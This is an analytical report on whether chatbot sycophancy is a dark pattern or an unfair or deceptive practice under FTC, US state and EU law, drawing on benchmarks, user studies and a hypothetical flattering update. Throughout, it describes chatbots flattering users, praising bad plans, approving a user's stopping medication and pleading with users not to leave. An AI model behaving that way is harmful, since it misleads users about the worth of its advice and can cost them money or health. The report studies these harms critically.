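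The paper's summary table lists sycophancy under "False Social and Emotional Connection", along with cute avatars and chatbots that pretend to have watched a film. One passage describes it as a way to prolong engagement, and another as a way to mislead users. The inconsistency is understandable, since flattery can do all of these things, but a regulator would have to choose because showing that flattery misled users requires evidence of what they believed, while showing that it prolonged engagement requires evidence of how long they stayed.

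Joshi and colleagues regard some patterns as dark on their own, including sneaky purchases and chatbots that play on users' emotions, but sycophancy is not among their examples. They think many other patterns become harmful mainly in combination, as when a company uses a customer's attachment to a chatbot to sell her things.

They recommend independent sycophancy benchmarks with public results, which would let customers compare products. They also suggest that companies offer a version of the chatbot without its social and emotional layers, possibly as the default. That might reduce attachment, but it would not necessarily improve the advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering advice swayed people just as much when the chatbot gave it in a flat, mechanical style.

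The report acknowledges in its footnotes that its definition is wider than the legal one. According to the report, the law covers commercial practices that induce people to give up something of value, such as money or data, while design researchers also count gradual psychological harms. Most of the harms of flattery in the experimental literature are gradual and psychological. Flattery's inclusion in the taxonomy is therefore a reason to investigate it, but does not show that it is illegal.

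An earlier attempt to measure chatbot dark patterns found relatively little flattery. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models released in 2023 and 2024 with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour. AI judges found sycophancy in 13% of replies to the prompts meant to provoke it, the lowest rate of the six. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude 3 Opus to 32% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o at 16%. The judges found "user retention", which mostly means attempts to befriend the user, in 77% of replies to the prompts for that category.

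These figures depend heavily on the definitions. Kran and colleagues defined sycophancy as dishonesty that reinforces a user's existing views, and put ingratiating behaviour under user retention. Much of what this report calls flattery could therefore fall under user retention, the category with the 77% rate. The prompts were also adversarial, and the researchers could not test the private instructions that companies give their consumer chatbots. There appear to be no published DarkBench results for newer models, so the benchmark is more useful as a record of older models than as evidence about current products.

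### Testing flattery against each element

The legal and academic definitions suggest five questions to ask about a suspected dark pattern. The table applies them to two familiar designs and two kinds of chatbot behaviour.

| Element | Pre-ticked box | Infinite scroll | Companion app's plea not to leave | Praise for a bad business plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface or design choice? | Yes | Yes | Usually, if it recurs across users | Indirect: training makes praise more likely |
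| Distorted choice? | Yes, about buying or consenting | Arguably, about when to stop | Yes, about leaving | Probably about the plan; unproven about the subscription |
| Hidden influence? | Partly: easy to overlook | No, though users may underestimate it | The plea is open, its purpose less so | The praise is open, its unreliability is not |
| Provider gains? | Yes, money or data | Yes, viewing time | Yes, longer sessions | Perhaps, if the user comes back |
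| Would the user object? | Usually | Users differ | Often | Likely if she wanted advice, less so if she wanted encouragement |

The pre-ticked box meets nearly every test. The companion's plea comes close, because it urges the user not to do what she has just said she wants to do. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the name "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for a wider class of designs that exploit people's bonds with human-like technology.

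Praise for a business plan is more like infinite scroll, which is easy to see and popular with many people. *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (2025) notes that researchers have nevertheless classed infinite scroll as a dark pattern because it keeps people on social media longer. In *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*, Luria, who co-wrote the taxonomy, told 404 Media that chatbots offer a follow-up action after each prompt "instead of infinite scroll". But reducing flattery may require retraining the model, whereas a company can remove infinite scroll by changing one feature.

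It is unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts as a user interface. California's privacy agency gives cookie banners and their buttons as examples, but its rules also require the words on them to be plain and easy to understand. In a chatbot, people use words to operate the product, and words are also what they come to it for. According to 404 Media, a companion app called Cute AI gave users who were trying to leave a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Those options are clearly part of an interface. If the chatbot wrote the same words in a message, the effect on the user might be similar, but a company could argue that the message was content. The FTC's phrase "design practices" largely avoids this problem, since training a model and writing its instructions are both ways of designing it.

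Suppose a user asks a chatbot about her plan to spend her savings on a café in a street where two have just closed, and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant. She now has to decide whether to open the café and whether to keep paying for the chatbot. The praise bears most directly on the café, in which the chatbot company has no stake. Dark-pattern law has mostly dealt with decisions like the one about paying, in which the customer gives the company money, data or time. The evidence that flattery affects that decision is thin, since Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to return to the chatbot, not willingness to pay.

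An undistorted choice is also hard to define. The obvious comparison for a pre-ticked box is an empty one. California's privacy rules provide a similar baseline by requiring that saying no take no longer and be no harder than saying yes. Business advice has no such baseline, because competent advisers can disagree about the same café. The closest substitute is a less flattering version of the same chatbot.

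**Hidden influence.** The café owner can see that the chatbot praised her plan, but not that it might have praised almost any plan, which she would need to know to decide how much weight to give the praise. The influence is more clearly hidden when a business secretly instructs a chatbot to steer customers, as in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026). Ordinary flattery may involve no secret instruction. However, a dark pattern need not be hidden. Nagging and confirmshaming are done openly, and Joshi and colleagues argue that emotional tactics can influence people who know they are talking to a machine.

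A company profits from flattery if it leads people to renew their subscriptions or see more adverts in a free version. Getting them to talk more is not necessarily profitable in itself, because every extra message costs money to process. The provider's gain matters more in academic definitions of dark patterns than in law. California's definition does not mention it, and neither does the FTC's description. Evidence of gain would still help a regulator explain why a company kept a design that served its users badly.

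### Do people notice flattery, and do they mind?

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 frequent chatbot users, all under 30, about 11 imagined conversations. For each conversation, participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral one, without knowing which was which, and said whether anything felt manipulative. Thirty-one noticed when a chatbot slipped unrequested product links into advice about sleep. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery when a chatbot gave a user an inflated estimate of their IQ.

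The participants had a neutral reply to compare with and were asked directly about manipulation. People using a chatbot at home usually have neither prompt, so they probably notice flattery less often. The sample was small and young, and some of the paper's totals disagree. The paper reports that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases, or 83%, but also gives an average of about 7.5 of the 11 patterns recognised, which would be 68%. Differences as large as 31 against 17 are still informative.

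Eight participants preferred the flattering reply even after identifying it as manipulative. The paper gives the total who identified it as manipulative as 17 in one place and 25 in another, so the eight were either about half or about a third of that group. One participant described such flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Six held the user responsible for what happened in that conversation.

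Others changed their minds when they saw an alternative. In another conversation, a user said they had stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them. One participant found this reply "heart-warming", but felt "deceived by the first answer" after reading the neutral version, which recommended talking to a healthcare provider. Shi and colleagues did not tell participants that a company had tuned a chatbot to agree with them to keep customers, so the interviews do not show how many would object to that. They do suggest that satisfaction with a flattering reply is weak evidence of consent to it, at least when the stakes are high.

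### Design choice or ordinary conversation?

The case for calling flattery a dark pattern starts with the fact that companies can adjust it. In Naveed and Fain's tests, changing a model's instructions made it far more or less likely to give in to pressure. Rates also differ widely between companies, and Kran and colleagues found that models from the same developer tended to behave alike. Nobody at the company writes the sentence that praises the café, but people there decide how likely such sentences are. If a regulator submitted the same 100 weak business plans to two versions of a chatbot, and one praised 60 while the other praised 20, the gap would result from design even though no single reply was predictable.

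A dark pattern also does not have to be deliberate. Dickinson, who is otherwise sceptical of broad definitions, describes how companies create dark patterns by accident. A test might show that swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons gets more people to join a mailing list. A designer who looks only at the sign-up rate could adopt the change without realising that it works by confusing people. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update carried a similar risk, because it could show that users liked the new version without showing why.

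The case against calling flattery a dark pattern is that it is part of a conversation, which depends on who is talking and what they want. A pre-ticked box is the same for every customer, but a chatbot may praise one plan, criticise the next and answer the same question differently tomorrow. Its praise is visible, and the user can ask it to be blunter. Some people want encouragement, and a rule that treated every generous remark as manipulation would also cover encouraging a nervous beginner. A shop assistant who tells every customer that the jacket suits them also distorts a choice for profit, but few people would call the shop's staff training a dark pattern.

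The comparison with the shop assistant helps companies less than it seems. Customers discount the assistant's compliment because they know the assistant wants to sell the jacket, whereas a company that sells a chatbot as an adviser invites people to treat its opinion as impartial, and many do. The argument about variation is also weaker than it looks, because a company can measure how often its chatbot flatters people even if it cannot predict when. The argument that people want flattery is stronger, particularly for a companion app whose users have asked for affection.

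Whether flattery counts as a dark pattern depends on whether it involves an interface and distorts a user's choice. Praise for a business plan does not meet the definition in California's privacy law, because the user is not making a choice about her data, and a reply may not be an interface. Flattery could meet the FTC's broader description if a regulator identified a design decision that increased it and a choice that users would otherwise have made differently. The strongest example would be a company that sold its chatbot as an adviser, had a less flattering version ready, and released the flattering one after finding that more customers renewed with it. The regulator would still have to show that customers renewed because the flattery misled them about the quality of the advice, not just because they enjoyed it.

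## Would it be an unfair or deceptive practice under US law?

Federal law does not ban dark patterns as such, so the FTC would have to show that flattery violates section 5 of the FTC Act. That section, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and the FTC needs to meet only one. Roughly, unfairness depends on what a practice does to customers, and deception on what the company led them to believe.

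To see how the tests work, suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot to ten million people for $20 a month. It tries an update on a small share of them, and thumbs-up clicks and return visits both rise. The company also runs both versions on a set of questions about money, health and quarrels in which the user is leaning toward a mistake. The old version corrects the user 80% of the time, and the new one 65%. The company releases the update to everyone without mentioning the drop.

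### The unfairness test

Congress wrote the current unfairness test into section 5(n) of the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The wording follows a 1980 letter from the FTC to two senators, which explains each part of the test.

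**Substantial injury** usually means lost money, according to the letter. Unwarranted risks to health and safety can also count. "Trivial or merely speculative" harms do not, and emotional harm ordinarily does not either. The best experiments on flattery found that it made people feel more in the right after a quarrel and less willing to apologise, which a court would probably regard as too subjective. Lost savings or a decision to stop taking medication would fit the test much more easily, but nobody has shown how often flattery causes them.

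The FTC has said that an injury can be substantial if it "does a small harm to a large number of people". Suppose that each month, one in 100 of the updated chatbot's 10 million subscribers asks it about a mistake that would cost them $200. The update leaves an extra 15% of these mistakes uncorrected, or 15,000 a month. If one in ten of those users acts on the mistake, 1,500 people lose a total of $300,000. That averages only three cents per subscriber each month, but it adds up to $3.6 million a year.

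The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-ten figure, because the company can measure how often its chatbot fails to correct people but not how many of them then act on the mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that many users allow for a chatbot's slant. If they do, the losses could be far smaller. The statute covers likely injury, so the FTC would not have to find 1,500 victims, but it would still need some evidence that people follow the advice.

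The update does make one part of the argument easier, because the FTC could compare the new version with the more accurate one that the company withdrew. If the chatbot had always flattered people, the company could say that they were better off with it than without it, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that slanted advice can be better than none.

The FTC's best argument is probably that **users could not avoid the injury**. The FTC normally expects customers to compare products and reject the bad ones, but it steps in when a seller "creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. In one of its examples, a company's servicemen took apart people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy something. In another, a dance studio's sales team would not let a customer leave the room until she had signed a contract. That is closer to a companion app's messages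 urging a user not to leave than to ordinary praise.

The FTC's examples of missing performance data are closer to flattery. It cites rules that made sellers label home insulation and post octane numbers at petrol pumps. Just as drivers cannot see the octane rating of fuel, chatbot users cannot tell from one reply whether they would have received the opposite advice if they had leaned the other way. In the invented case, the company knows that corrections fell from 80% to 65%, but its customers do not. The FTC also objects to sellers who fail to generate such data, so a company might not avoid liability by never testing for flattery.

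The company could answer that users can ask for blunt criticism or try a second chatbot. The FTC does not expect people to take every possible precaution, such as hiring experts to test everything they buy. But asking another chatbot takes little effort, and a court might expect someone to do at least that before investing their savings.

But people need a reason to check, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering model objective. Growing publicity about flattery helps the company's case, because users who know that chatbots flatter can be more careful. It helps less when an update makes the product worse, because users could know that chatbots flatter without knowing that this one had become worse last week.

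The benefits of flattery are a harder issue for the FTC. It will call a practice unfair only if it is "injurious in its net effects", and it also considers the burden of any remedy. The company would cite its higher approval ratings as evidence of a benefit. A pleasant manner probably does count as one, since people pay for entertainment and companionship, and section 5(n) does not exclude such benefits. The FTC could argue that pleasant feelings should not count for much as a benefit, because hurt feelings are usually too subjective to count as an injury. That seems fair, but no rule requires a court to treat the two alike.

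A better reply is that the company could have kept the pleasant manner and dropped the bad advice. Warmth and agreement can be at least partly separated, since flattering advice sways people even when its tone is flat. But participants in Naveed and Fain's study found the most accurate assistant less respectful, so part of what users enjoy is evidently the agreement itself.

The remedy would take little work in this case because the company still has the old version. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. If no better version existed, the company would have to retrain the model and might end up with one that discouraged people too much. A court would then have more reason to find that the benefits outweighed the injury.

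The unfairness case looks plausible if the FTC can show that the update worsened advice about money or health and that people acted on that advice, but weak if the only evidence is that users felt better about their quarrels.

### The deception test

Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness. Under the FTC's policy statement (1983), a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices or conduct regarding a product. The FTC does not have to show a separate injury, because in its view "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". It also does not have to show that anyone was actually misled.

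The simplest case against flattery would arise if the company in the example advertised "honest advice you can rely on" while knowing that its chatbot now tells users what they want to hear more often. The claim is about what the product does, a reasonable customer could believe it, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The FTC also presumes that omitted information is material when the seller knew, or should have known, that customers needed it. The company's own test results would help show this.

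The company might call the slogan puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary customers do not take seriously. "Your brilliant new friend" would probably be puffery. But the FTC rejected this defence when a company sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable. A promise of honest advice is easier to take literally than a promise of a miracle, particularly from a company that tests how often its chatbot corrects people.

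A small notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not necessarily help. The FTC warns that routine disclaimers may not cure a misleading message, and this one mentions mistakes in general rather than bias toward the user's view. Someone who knows only that a chatbot makes mistakes might ask the same question several times and be reassured when the answers agree. If the chatbot is biased toward the user's view, that agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

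Marketing aimed at a particular group can strengthen the case, because the FTC then considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. It gives children and terminally ill people as examples. By the same reasoning, it could judge an advert for a companion chatbot for teenagers by how a reasonable teenager would understand it.

It is harder to argue that a chatbot's praise is itself the misleading statement. The FTC does pursue opinions that misrepresent their basis, and praise for a business plan might seem to rest on an assessment of the plan when nearly any plan would have earned it. However, a deceptive statement must affect decisions about a product or service, and the user's plan is not something the company sells. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that section 5 covers claims about products, not the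 content of expressive products. They note that the FTC's AI cases have concerned claims like the one that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. This objection would be weaker if the chatbot praised a user's decision to buy a more expensive subscription.

### When a company promises nothing

There is no simple deception case if the company makes no promise about the chatbot's advice. A company that advertises its companion app as "someone who is always on your side" has described the product accurately. A company can also release a general-purpose chatbot while making hardly any claims about it.

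Leaving out useful information is not always deceptive. In a case about a baking company's nutrition claims, the FTC said that the duty to disclose depended on what the advertisement had claimed. The FTC could also use the more general principle that selling a product implies it is fit for the purposes for which it is sold. A tax chatbot that agrees with customers' mistakes would fail that standard, but it is less clear what a general-purpose chatbot is for. If its adverts showed people asking it about their health, the FTC could argue that the company was selling health advice, even if the adverts never stated this.

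A deception case may also leave the flattery in place, because the company could simply withdraw the slogan or tell customers that it has tuned the chatbot to be agreeable. Customers would then be better informed, which has some value. But many people prefer a flattering chatbot when they have the choice, so they might keep using it.

### How state laws differ

*Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) describes state consumer laws as prohibiting material misrepresentations that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, so the "honest advice" slogan would be risky in most of the country. Beyond that common core, the laws vary a good deal, as the main consumer statutes of five states show.

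| State | Grounds besides deception | Maximum penalty per violation in a suit by the state | What private plaintiffs must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unfair or unlawful practices | $2,500 | Loss of money or property |
| Massachusetts | Unfair practices | $5,000 | An injury distinct from the violation |
| New Jersey | Unconscionable or abusive practices | $10,000, then $20,000 for repeat offences | A definite loss of money or property |
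| New York | Unfair or abusive practices, for the attorney general only | $5,000 | Injury from a deceptive practice |
| Texas | Unconscionable conduct, in private suits | $10,000 | Economic damages or mental anguish |

Some states define unfairness more broadly than section 5(n) does. Massachusetts courts still consider whether conduct was immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous, a test the FTC drew up in the 1960s. The FTC said in 1980 that it had never relied on that ground alone and would not in future, because such conduct nearly always injured consumers or broke public policy anyway. In Massachusetts, though, proof that a company kept a chatbot flattering to retain subscribers could itself count as evidence of unfairness.

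California courts have used several definitions of unfairness in consumer cases, some of them close to the federal one. The state's ban on "unlawful" practices is simpler because plaintiffs can rely on a breach of another law, which could include a law on chatbots. New York's general consumer statute covered only deception until February 2026. It now also covers unfair practices, which it defines much as federal law does, and abusive ones, such as taking unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding.

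Courts first used unconscionability to refuse to enforce grossly one-sided contracts, and consumer statutes also apply it to companies' conduct. In Texas it means taking advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree". That could describe a company whose chatbot keeps flattering a plainly delusional user, but it fits poorly when a chatbot tells a competent adult that their business plan is good. The Texas statute also defines a consumer as someone who buys, or seeks to buy, goods or services, so a person who uses a free chatbot may have no claim.

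States can generally sue without showing that a customer lost money, whereas private plaintiffs need an injury of their own. New Jersey's statute, for example, applies whether or not anyone was misled or damaged. But a state that alleges unfairness may still need evidence of injury if its definition of unfairness follows the federal one.

Penalties per violation can make a state case far more expensive than a federal one. If a California court counted one violation for each of 100,000 subscribers who saw a false advert, the maximum would be $250 million. Courts have discretion over how to count violations and can set a much lower figure, but a company deciding whether to settle would still have to take the maximum seriously.

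### The FTC's current policy

The FTC's most relevant current document is its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026), the FTC believes companies are likely to deceive people if they "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclaimers. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) quotes the FTC as calling truth and accuracy "in many cases implicit objectives" of users' requests.

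This theory could apply even to a company that makes no promises. If customers expect accuracy by default, a company that sacrifices accuracy for return visits would have to tell them. According to Reed Smith, the FTC mentions profit as one motive for steering. The disclosure could not be buried in the terms of service because, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains, it would have to be clear, persistent and prominent.

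However, the Commission does not seem to have flattery in mind. The examples in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) concern ideology, political pressure and attempts to avoid liability under state law. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

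The proposal also treats hallucinations more leniently, as limits of the technology. A company would no doubt make the same argument about flattery that arose unintentionally during training. The argument would be much less convincing for the hypothetical update, because the company saw the drop in accuracy before releasing it.

The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that even a final version would not be binding law. Courts would decide for themselves what section 5 means.

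The three groups also criticise the FTC for citing no survey or complaint data to show what consumers expect. They note that companies make different promises: xAI has marketed its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", and Anthropic has described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC could fill this gap fairly easily for flattery by asking users whether they expect a chatbot to favour their view of a dispute, and whether they would pay as much for one that did.

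The proposal also aims to displace state laws that, in the FTC's view, would force AI companies to deceive their customers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argues that the usual grounds for overriding state law fit poorly with the FTC Act. A state law against flattery seems unlikely to conflict with the proposal anyway, because it would push chatbots toward accuracy.

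Earlier advice from Atleson, an FTC lawyer, came closer to addressing flattery as a sales technique. In *Succor Borne Every Minute*, he told companies not to exploit people's attachment to a chatbot to sell them more services, and said that a bot should not plead with customers who try to cancel. He described making bots perform as if they were human as a deliberate design choice. But this was a staff blog post from before the present leadership, so it is weak evidence of which cases the Commission would bring now.

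### What the FTC can do without a new rule

The FTC can already bring a case about flattery. Sayyed (2026), in comments on the proposal, considers it settled that AI products are not exempt from section 5. But the FTC has limited powers over a first offence. Under the U.S. Code, it can file a complaint, hold a hearing and order the company to stop, and the company can appeal to a federal court. The company faces civil penalties if it later violates a final order. The statute sets these at up to $10,000 per violation and counts each day of continued disobedience separately. Inflation adjustments had raised that maximum above $50,000 by 2024.

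The company in the example would therefore pay no federal penalty under section 5 for releasing its update. Getting money back for customers is also difficult. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC has usually had to win an order first and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC might be able to prove this for the "honest advice" slogan, but it would find it much harder for a flattering chatbot sold without any promise.

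A formal rule would let the FTC seek penalties from companies that knowingly broke it, without first getting an order against each one. But such a rule has to define the forbidden practice specifically, and experts disagree about the milder forms of flattery, so a workable rule would probably have to be narrow.

### Is existing law enough?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general laws against fraud and harm can usually deal with new technology. He thinks that legislators know too little about fast-moving products to write detailed rules, that large companies tend to shape such rules in their own favour, and that the rules are hard to change once outdated.

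The short history of chatbot flattery gives him some support. A law drafted just after the GPT-4o episode might well have restricted training on thumbs-up clicks, but a year later Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the largest effect they measured came from user profiles. A general ban on misleading customers would have covered false claims about either the training or the profiles.

Dickinson also worries that laws forbidding manipulation as well as deception can prohibit truthful offers merely because the offers are very persuasive and a regulator thinks people should turn them down. The worry is reasonable for companion apps, whose users may know that they are paying for affection.

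His account of why general law works is less reassuring when applied to flattery. He regards sellers' concern for their reputation as one of the main protections for consumers, with government enforcement as a useful supplement where buyers lack information or lawsuits cost too much. But flattered customers often do not know that anything is wrong, and nobody would sue over a three-cent loss. The FTC makes a similar assumption about reputation. It is slower to bring deception cases over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily evaluate, because sellers want repeat business. Yet people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, even though the flattery makes its advice worse.

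This is a good argument for enforcing the existing law vigorously. It supports a new law only where the existing one falls short, mainly with companies that promise nothing and with first offences that carry no federal penalty. One modest option would be to copy the octane rule and make companies publish how often their chatbots side with users who are wrong. Customers could still choose a flattering chatbot. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories are open to disclosure rules of this general kind, but think current benchmarks are too unreliable to be mandatory.

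## Do EU consumer, platform and AI laws forbid it?

A consumer authority in the EU needs less proof of harm than the FTC does in an unfairness case. It has to show only that a practice was likely to distort consumers' decisions, not that it injured anyone. But no EU law in force mentions flattery, so an authority would have to rely on general wording in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the Digital Services Act or the AI Act. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act, parts of which would suit a case about chatbots better.

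The hypothetical company from the US analysis sells a chatbot by subscription and earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU. It releases an update without telling customers that the chatbot now corrects their mistakes 65% of the time, down from 80%.

### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

This 2005 directive is the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers. It applies to all types of traders, including those based outside the EU that target consumers there, as the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. An American chatbot company with European subscribers therefore has to comply. National authorities and courts enforce the directive.

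An authority could argue that the company misled consumers or treated them aggressively. If neither argument works, it can use the directive's general clause, which makes a practice unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. For any of these arguments, the authority must show that the practice was likely to lead consumers to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. An annex also lists practices that are always unfair, but none of them resembles flattery.

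The directive covers only conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A company could object that its chatbot's replies are the product, and that a bad reply is a defect covered by separate EU rules on contracts for digital services. But the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the directive broadly. In a 2015 case, a Hungarian cable company had given a customer the wrong end date for his billing period, and he ended up paying two providers at once. The court held that a single wrong answer to a single customer could be a misleading practice. However, that answer concerned the customer's own contract, and most flattering replies don't. An authority would do better to challenge the company's decision to release the update and keep quiet about it, because that decision is plainly part of supplying the service.

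A transactional decision is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, such as renewing a subscription. Deciding to open a café because a chatbot praised the plan is not a transactional decision about the chatbot. Someone preparing to go into business also may not count as a consumer for that purpose.

It is less clear whether continuing to chat counts as a transactional decision. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that the term includes decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering the shop. Commission guidance from 2021 similarly treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. The guidance does not bind courts, but if they follow it, the existing research on flattery becomes much more useful. Cheng and colleagues found that people wanted to return to a flattering chatbot,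 which is weak evidence in a case about subscriptions but close to what the authority has to prove in a case about continued use.

The authority would also need to show why people returned. The directive concerns practices that impair consumers' ability to make an informed decision. It could protect someone who returns because she believes the chatbot's advice is impartial, but not someone who returns only because she enjoys using it. Cheng and colleagues did not separate people who wanted to return because they thought the advice was impartial from people who liked being agreed with.

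The directive normally protects the average consumer, whom the Court of Justice describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A company would argue that such a person knows chatbots flatter and allows for it, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have done. The court made this defence harder in 2024, when it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. An authority would still need evidence that a bias was likely to affect the consumer's decision in that case.

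If the company advertised "honest advice you can rely on", the case would be much the same as in the US. EU law may offer more against a company that promises nothing. Even without making a claim in an advert, a trader misleads consumers if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The drop from 80% to 65% could well count as material because it concerns whether the product still does what many people use it for, although the company would rightly reply that customers do not need every test result.

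Flattery is rarely aggressive in the directive's sense. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer, and praise usually applies no pressure. A companion app that pleads with a departing user comes closer, since courts consider persistence. They also consider whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. For example, a chatbot might remember that a user has just lost her husband and mention him while selling her a more expensive plan. This would fit the second factor well, except that nobody at the company may have known about the bereavement, and it is unclear whether a court would treat information in the chatbot's memory as the company's own knowledge.

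The general clause, which requires professional diligence, is more flexible. Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. An authority could argue that a careful company tests for flattery and can keep it low, citing OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before each release and the wide differences between models in the Meta study. The company could reply that there is no agreed standard, since benchmarks give different results on which models flatter most.

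In a position paper, European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of civil-liberties groups, asks legislators to settle part of this argument by extending the duty of professional diligence to foreseeable effects on attention and wellbeing, and by letting regulators examine companies' optimisation data. For a chatbot company, that data could include the weight it gives to user approval in training.

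Vulnerable consumers receive extra protection. The court judges a practice by its effect on an average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could foresee this. The group must be identifiable and vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. This rule would help in a case about people who are prone to delusions. A chatbot company could hardly claim now that it couldn't foresee the risk to them, although no one has yet proved that flattery caused the delusions. The evidence is weaker for lonely people, because flattery did not affect them more than others in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

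The directive probably covers the hidden drop in accuracy if the authority can link it to customers' decisions to stay, but it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that merely praises users a lot. The Chartered Governance Institute likewise thinks the directive may apply to addictive features in general if they influence transactional decisions.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Under Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an online platform may not design, organise or operate its interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The decisions don't have to be about buying or using anything, so the café would be less of a problem. It also doesn't matter much whether a chatbot's reply counts as an interface, which is uncertain in California, because the Act defines an online interface as any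 software, including websites and apps. A company that trains its chatbot to please people is arguably designing and operating that software.

However, Article 25 covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store information for their users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not do this. But some chatbots are part of products with platform features, such as a companion app that lets users publish characters for others to talk to, or a social network with a chatbot built into its feed. An authority could then argue that Article 25 covers the chatbot too, while the company would answer that the private chat is a separate service.

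ChatGPT's duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) depend on how it is classified. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. The Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" at 45 million, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to do so. Under Articles 34 and 35, very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health, according to a DSA Observatory policy brief (2026). A designated ChatGPT search service might therefore have to examine whether flattery harms its users' mental health. Article 25 would still not apply, because it covers platforms and not search engines.

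Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by EU data-protection law. An authority that establishes that flattery is a commercial practice may therefore be unable to use Article 25 against it. If "covered" means every commercial practice that the directive governs, Article 25 would rarely apply to businesses dealing with consumers. If it means only practices that the directive forbids, Article 25 could still apply to flattery that distorts decisions without affecting a purchase.

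The DSA Observatory concludes that the Digital Services Act does not directly address harmful engagement-driven design, which seems right for standalone chatbots. At most, a very large service would have to treat flattery as a risk to reduce. That could be valuable because the company would need to study the problem and record what it had done.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This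 ban also applies only where the exploitation distorts behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

Both bans took effect in February 2025. They apply to AI systems whether or not the company runs a platform, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes chatbots' obligations under the Act as minimal unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices.

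In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission reads "purposefully" to cover manipulative techniques that a system learns without anyone intending it, for instance because training on human feedback rewards them. Preference training produces flattery in a similar way, so this reading does not exclude it.

In one of the guidelines' chatbot examples, a company builds a wellbeing chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous exercise. The Commission thinks the ban can apply if serious health problems are likely to follow, even though the company did not intend them. Another is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. Both examples combine a method of influence with severe harm. Flattery could be the method in a similar case, but the guidelines do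 not treat agreement or praise as manipulative in itself.

They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A persuasive system may appeal to people's emotions as well as their reason, as long as it is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Ordinary commercial practices that comply with other laws are not manipulative in themselves.

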